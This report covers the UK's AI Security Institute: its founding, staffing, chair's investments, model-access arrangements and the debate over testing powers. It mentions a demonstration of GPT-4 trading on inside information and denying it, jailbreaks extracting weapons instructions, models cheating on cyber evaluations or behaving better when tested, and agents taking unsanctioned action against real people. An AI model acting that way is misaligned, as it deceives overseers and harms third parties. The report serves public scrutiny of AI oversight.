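Hogarth wrote that good start-ups send regular updates to their investors, and he published four updates of his own in his first year. He chose the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI as his main measure.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | – |
| September 2023 | – | over 50 years | 4 |
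| October 2023 | – | 150 years | 11 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | over 20 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | – | – |

In June 2023 the department's one researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join its roughly 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth repeated the figure of one researcher in several reports, but it covered only that department. Other parts of the state, such as the intelligence agency GCHQ, already had AI specialists. The taskforce was new in that it brought outside researchers into government to work on frontier models.

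By September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce had recruited Yarin Gal, an Oxford specialist in machine learning, as research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge was helping to plan its research. Its advisory board included the head of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, Yoshua Bengio, and Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. Its first four partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the security company Trail of Bits.

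In October Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join had been the taskforce's hardest problem. Industry pay had risen sharply, and the big labs also offered prestige and a chance to learn. Still, the team's experience had tripled in seven weeks. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on AGI governance, and Rumman Chowdhury came from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit she had co-founded to test AI for social harms. One of the new partners, Apollo Research, studies whether models deceive people.

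Researchers also need many specialised chips to run large experiments on a model's inner workings, though anyone can put questions to one. Companies had these chips, but most public bodies did not. The taskforce at first used equipment from the data science team at 10 Downing Street. It then helped set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with thousands of chips.

The pace had slowed by February 2024. In his third report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) recorded 18 more years of experience since November. Irving and Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, were joining as research directors. But Krueger was returning to academic work, and Chowdhury, whose appointment Hogarth had announced only in October, was stepping away to concentrate on other projects. Hogarth aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. In May he reported that he had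 more than 30, but he gave no new total for years of experience. He also reported that Leung was now chief technology officer and that the institute would open an office in San Francisco.

Dropping that measure was no great loss, because one senior hire could change it a lot and it didn't measure whether the team's tests were any good. It also seems to have overstated the team's experience. The 168 years averaged about seven for each of the 23 researchers, yet Irving, the star recruit, had only eight years in machine learning in total.

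### Staff, pay and money in 2026

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute said on its website that it had more than 100 technical staff. Hogarth's 2024 figures were also for technical researchers, so by that comparison the technical team more than tripled in two years. The New York Times had reported "roughly 100 employees" in May, but that number probably leaves out the institute's policy, operations and strategy teams.

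The New York Times also writes that the institute has £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will get about $10 million this year. These sums cover different periods. The institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, so £360 million would last it more than five years. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, roughly nine times the American budget, although most of the leading labs are based in the United States.

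The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which the government bought for academics as well as the institute.

Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Hogarth predicted this in October 2023, when he wrote that "we can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". The team's growth suggests he was right about recruitment.

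Keeping people may be harder, and some staff describe their time at the institute as a "tour of duty". UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024. Irving, by then chief scientist, left in 2026 to return to California and start a non-profit. He gave family reasons and did not mention pay, so a higher pay ceiling might not have kept him. His departure still shows how much a young institution can depend on a few people who are hard to replace. In his farewell essay, he invited experienced researchers to apply for his job.

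MPs have noticed the same weakness. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* credited the institute's success to its access to talent and to companies' voluntary cooperation, and said the government must protect and strengthen both. The committee, which has members from three parties, also concluded that the government cannot manage AI safety without assembling the right skills, which is close to Hogarth's answer to Schmidt.

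The institute's researchers are "neutral" in the sense that the company whose model they test does not pay them, but they may still share the industry's assumptions about which risks matter and how to measure them. Leung and Irving had both worked at OpenAI, other early recruits came from DeepMind and Microsoft, and Summerfield had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. Few people outside the industry knew how to test a frontier model, so Hogarth had little choice but to hire people with ties to it.

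### Hogarth's own investments

Neutrality was a harder question for Hogarth because he owned shares in companies the taskforce would deal with. The official register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), lists four holdings within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic; Conjecture, a London start-up working on alignment; Lakera, which protects AI systems from attack; and Stability AI, best known for its image generator.

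He sold the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, though officials had judged it out of scope. This was a wise precaution, because by October 2023 Faculty was one of the taskforce's partners. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI.

Unusually, Hogarth sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than their value on the day of sale. He therefore could not profit from anything that happened after he took office, including his own actions. The buyers would have gained from any rise in between, and the register does not list them.

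The condition turned out to be costly. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. Hogarth's stake would have grown by less than that, since new investors dilute the old ones. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told the newspaper. He called the choice "expensive" but correct, because he believed government had a role in getting the technology right.

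While he is chair, he also may not take part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he has a financial interest, or share confidential information from the job with his outside interests. He has kept working at Plural but stays out of the fund's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope.

The arrangement deals well with the most obvious worry, that the chair of a testing body might go easy on a company he partly owns. It deals less well with his investing through Plural. Hogarth can learn what the next generation of models will be able to do before other investors know. That would help him judge almost any software start-up, including many that have nothing to do with the institute. Even if he keeps the information secret, he will still know it when he chooses investments. In February 2025 he was also a director of Oriole Networks, which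 develops optical links for AI data centres and stands to gain if companies keep building them.

In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, the first vice-chair of Hogarth's advisory board. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal and require a change of role. Clifford's position is harder to defend than Hogarth's, since he joined an AI company while holding public office, whereas Hogarth sold his shares in one. But Onwurah's question also applies to Hogarth, who chairs the institute while working at an investment fund.

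### Money for outside researchers

The institute also funds research elsewhere. Hogarth gave one reason in May 2024, when he wrote that many risks come from how people use a model rather than from the model itself, so the institute was launching a programme to make society more resilient. Another reason, which follows from Irving's criticism of the labs, is that outside researchers may try approaches to alignment that the companies have ignored.

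The largest effort of this kind is the Alignment Project. Irving announced it with more than £15 million for research on alignment and on control, which means keeping an AI system in check even if it has the wrong goals. The institute's partners include other governments, companies, venture capitalists and philanthropists. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Irving and his colleagues found about 100 of them very promising, but were £13–17 million short of what they needed to fund them all. If the fund was still around £15 million, it could have paid for roughly half of the promising projects, at an average of about £300,000 each.

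Irving was appealing for donors, so he had a reason to be enthusiastic about the applications. Even so, the response suggests that by then the field lacked money more than ideas. One call for proposals had produced about as many promising projects as the core AGI labs had alignment researchers, by the count Hogarth cited in 2023. The companies are helping to pay for a programme run by the body that tests their models, which is slightly at odds with Hogarth's wish for independence, although the grants go to outside researchers.

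### Changes at the top and Hogarth's term

The institute has had three directors. Ilott moved to a senior AI post in the department in 2025, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him. Beaumont served as interim director for almost a year before returning to GCHQ. Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's AI adviser, succeeded him in August 2026. De Zoete had led the effort to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

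Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* presents him as a newcomer, but the UK government's official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and has since held several senior posts at the institute. He and de Zoete bring some continuity while the technical leadership is thinner. Leung had been dividing her time between the institute and Downing Street since August 2025, when she became the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up both jobs for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute lost its chief scientist and its full-time technology chief within months of each other.

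Hogarth has outlasted all of them in his original post. The New York Times called him chair in May 2026, and so did the institute's website in June. The September announcement about Leung did not mention a new chair, so he was probably still in post in December 2026. Some online biographies say he left in February 2025, probably because the register closes one entry on 9 February of that year. It opens another the next day under the institute's new name, with an end date of 9 December 2025, but he stayed beyond that date too.

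The clearest recent example of the government using its own expertise came on 30 November, when Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about companies that use AI to improve AI. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham replied by reading from a letter that de Zoete and Burnikell had sent him the day before. They wrote that there was evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, but that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". Burnham's trust in his officials does not prove them right, but he could answer a technical question about the leading labs without relying on the labs for an explanation, which is what Hogarth had wanted the taskforce to make possible.

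## Access to frontier models and the institute's authority

No British law requires AI companies to give the institute access to their models. The institute tests frontier models because their developers let it, and that access began with promises that politicians and chief executives made in 2023.

### What the companies agreed at Bletchley Park

The New York Times traces the institute to a meeting at 10 Downing Street that year, where Altman, Amodei and Hassabis told Sunak that AI was developing at a pace that surprised even them. In June, Sunak announced that their three companies would give Britain early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes.

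He widened the promise in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In a separate statement, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft that governments would have a role in testing the next generation of models before and after release. The statement had no legal force, and it did not specify how long a test should last or what would happen if a model did badly.

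Sunak had given the diplomacy to Matt Clifford and a senior official, Jonathan Black, while Hogarth's job was to supply evidence. Researchers from his taskforce showed delegates what could go wrong with frontier models. In one demonstration, built by Apollo Research, GPT-4 managed investments for an imaginary firm, traded on inside information and then denied having done so. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit, with Hogarth as chair. Hogarth had proposed taking God-like AI out of private hands less than seven months earlier, but the institute needed AI companies' permission to examine their models.

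### What access means in practice

A company can let testers put questions to a model much as a customer would, or it can give them a version without safeguards. Testers can use the first kind of access to find out how hard it is to make the model misbehave, and the second to find out what it is able to do. In May 2026 The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them weapons instructions that it had at first refused to provide. The same team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest model.

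Testers want a model early enough for the developer to act on what they find, but the developer may keep changing it until launch. In November 2025, for example, the AI Security Institute reported on the alignment of Claude Opus 4.5 after testing a pre-release snapshot. The institute found in 2026 that an AI agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more compute, so a short test may understate what a patient attacker could achieve. Cheating can also inflate scores, and the institute found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

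The institute sends its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. The institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. Its first public analysis of trends drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models and gave the results in aggregate, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). This secrecy is reasonable because a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it usually prevents outsiders from checking whether a company fixed what the institute found. The institute does not certify models as safe, and the company alone decides whether to release them.

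### The dispute of 2024 and the joint tests

The arrangement ran into trouble within months. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that companies were pressing the institute to explain what its tests involved and how long they would take. In April Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute their latest models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected that companies could not go through a different process in every country.

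In his February progress report, Hogarth had said that pre-deployment testing had begun, but he did not say whose models the institute was testing. His statement and Politico's report could both be true, because limited access to one company's model would have been enough to begin testing. In May the institute published results for five models without naming them, so it remained unclear whose models it had tested.

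The British and American institutes had already partly answered Clegg's objection by agreeing on 1 April to test models jointly and share access to them. In June Anthropic said it had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British institute before release, and that the institute had passed its results to the American institute. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1. They got past the upgraded Claude model's safeguards in most cases. They tested both models before release, but published their report on Claude four weeks after Anthropic released it and their report on o1 thirteen days after OpenAI released it.

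### Mythos

By April 2026 the institute was in a much better position. Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Six days after the announcement, the institute reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyberattacks. One of these, an attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. A few weeks later GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations from start to finish.

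Security experts widely cited the Mythos findings, which is good evidence for Hogarth's view that a government needs its own testers. But it was Anthropic, not the institute, that kept Mythos off the market, and the company was free to release it.

The institute still had no regulatory power, and the companies did not tell its researchers how they trained their best models. Without that information, testers can see how a model behaves but often have to guess why. This matters most if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a possibility the institute is studying.

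Companies have no say over tests of open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. The British and American institutes evaluated one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, in July 2026, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. But anyone can copy an open-weight model once it is released, so a worrying result may come too late to stop its spread. The British institute found that recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

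### Spreading the approach abroad

The Bletchley summit also commissioned the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a shared account of the science partly inspired by the UN's climate panel. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and Hogarth's institute coordinated the work. The interim version, published in May 2024, set out the evidence on AI progress and risks, including where experts disagreed. It did not commit governments to anything or recommend policies. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

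A few days after the interim report, a second summit took place in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This was closer to the slowdown Hogarth wanted than anything the companies had agreed at Bletchley, but each company would still set its own limits and judge whether it had crossed them.

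Many of them did publish frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without detailed safety information. Google said it was honouring its commitments, but according to *TIME* it had given the institute the model only after release. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone made little sense while competitors carried on. Hogarth had given the same reason in 2023 for wanting governments to step in.

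The Seoul summit also led to an international network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, including one in 2025 on AI agents, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Members don't have to give each other access to models or act on test results. By 2026 the network had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met most recently in Seoul in July, and Australia had by then opened its own institute after a visit from Jade Leung. The British model has therefore spread as a way of measuring AI, but there is little agreement on what governments should do about the results.

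### Labour's promise and the change of name

Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), confirms that the government had still not introduced such a law by October 2026. A new criminal justice act gave ministers power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power.

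Ministers usually said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that Baroness Lloyd gave this answer in October 2025 when asked in the Lords whether the institute would gain binding powers. The principle works for a medical chatbot or a recruitment tool, but it does not help much with a model that is dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it.

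Kyle renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with the defence ministry's scientists. Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, regretted the exclusion of bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more worried about the military connection. She welcomed the prospect of scrutiny for defence AI, but warned that superficial checks could give unready systems "a clean chit" and that evaluators needed to be insulated from industry partnerships. The AI Security Institute has since moved closer to industry by signing or deepening agreements with Google DeepMind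 and Microsoft, though it would struggle to test their unreleased models without some agreement.

Hogarth's account is mostly right about the technical work. The institute's research on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, alignment and loss of control all continued after the renaming, as did some work on AI's effects on society, including studies of how chatbots persuade people and whether they misinform voters. But "from the start" is an overstatement. In 2023 he had proudly announced the recruitment of Rumman Chowdhury, who specialised in testing AI for social harms. Bias had been a small part of the institute's work, and the government dropped it.

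### The institute under Andy Burnham

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the technology department, which included the institute. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes him as scattering responsibility for technology across government. According to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026), ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department.

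The institute's political standing still rose. Burnham brought the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, into Cabinet and later created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. He has also praised Sunak for founding the institute, which he called "a global asset". Like few of Sunak's other projects, the idea has survived two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party.

Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that MPs had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months to be offered a date, which fell in a recess. The institute gave evidence on 13 October, the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

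### Is testing without powers enough?

In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for PoliticsHome, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Its position is awkward because it advises a government that is deciding whether to regulate AI companies, and it needs those companies' goodwill to give useful advice.

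In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described how relying on companies' goodwill might fail. A company could refuse to share a model before release, keep quiet about an incident, or ignore the institute when the two disagreed about a risk. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any legal right of access to models and of any power to halt a release. Another gap concerns models that companies use internally. Pre-deployment testing is designed around the risks of release, but a developer can use an unreleased model to build its successor, and an agent can escape from a laboratory before it reaches a customer.

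The institute's work supports the case for deeper access. In their letter of 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". They also said there was no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Six months earlier, the institute had published a report on how well today's oversight of AI systems would hold up as models improve and how it might fail. If oversight does weaken, testers will probably need to know more about a model's training and inner workings, which is the information companies guard most closely.

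Testing also carries risks. In 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and tightened its security. But an inspector with legal powers would need oversight too, and the delay in meeting MPs suggests that the institute's accountability needs attention.

Burnham has adopted part of the critics' case. On 30 November he proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, and he told MPs that these experts could be embedded in the labs. For now, though, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents the institute's evaluations as an offer that companies can decline.

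His ministers have not settled on a domestic law. Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing if it seemed useful, while boasting that Britain's access to unreleased models was "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he reasoned that most frontier AI comes from the US and China, so Britain might lose access to the technology if it acted alone.

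Reynolds has a point about a power to block releases. A company could launch elsewhere, and Britain would lose the product without making anyone safer. His argument is weaker against a duty to let the institute test a model before it goes on sale, because the leading companies say they already do this voluntarily. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation, and American companies still sell in the EU. Britain has less leverage because its market is smaller, but it has testers whom the companies find useful. Hogarth's 2023 essay gives reason to expect voluntary promises to fail when a company is rushing to beat a rival, so a legal right of access would make the most difference then.
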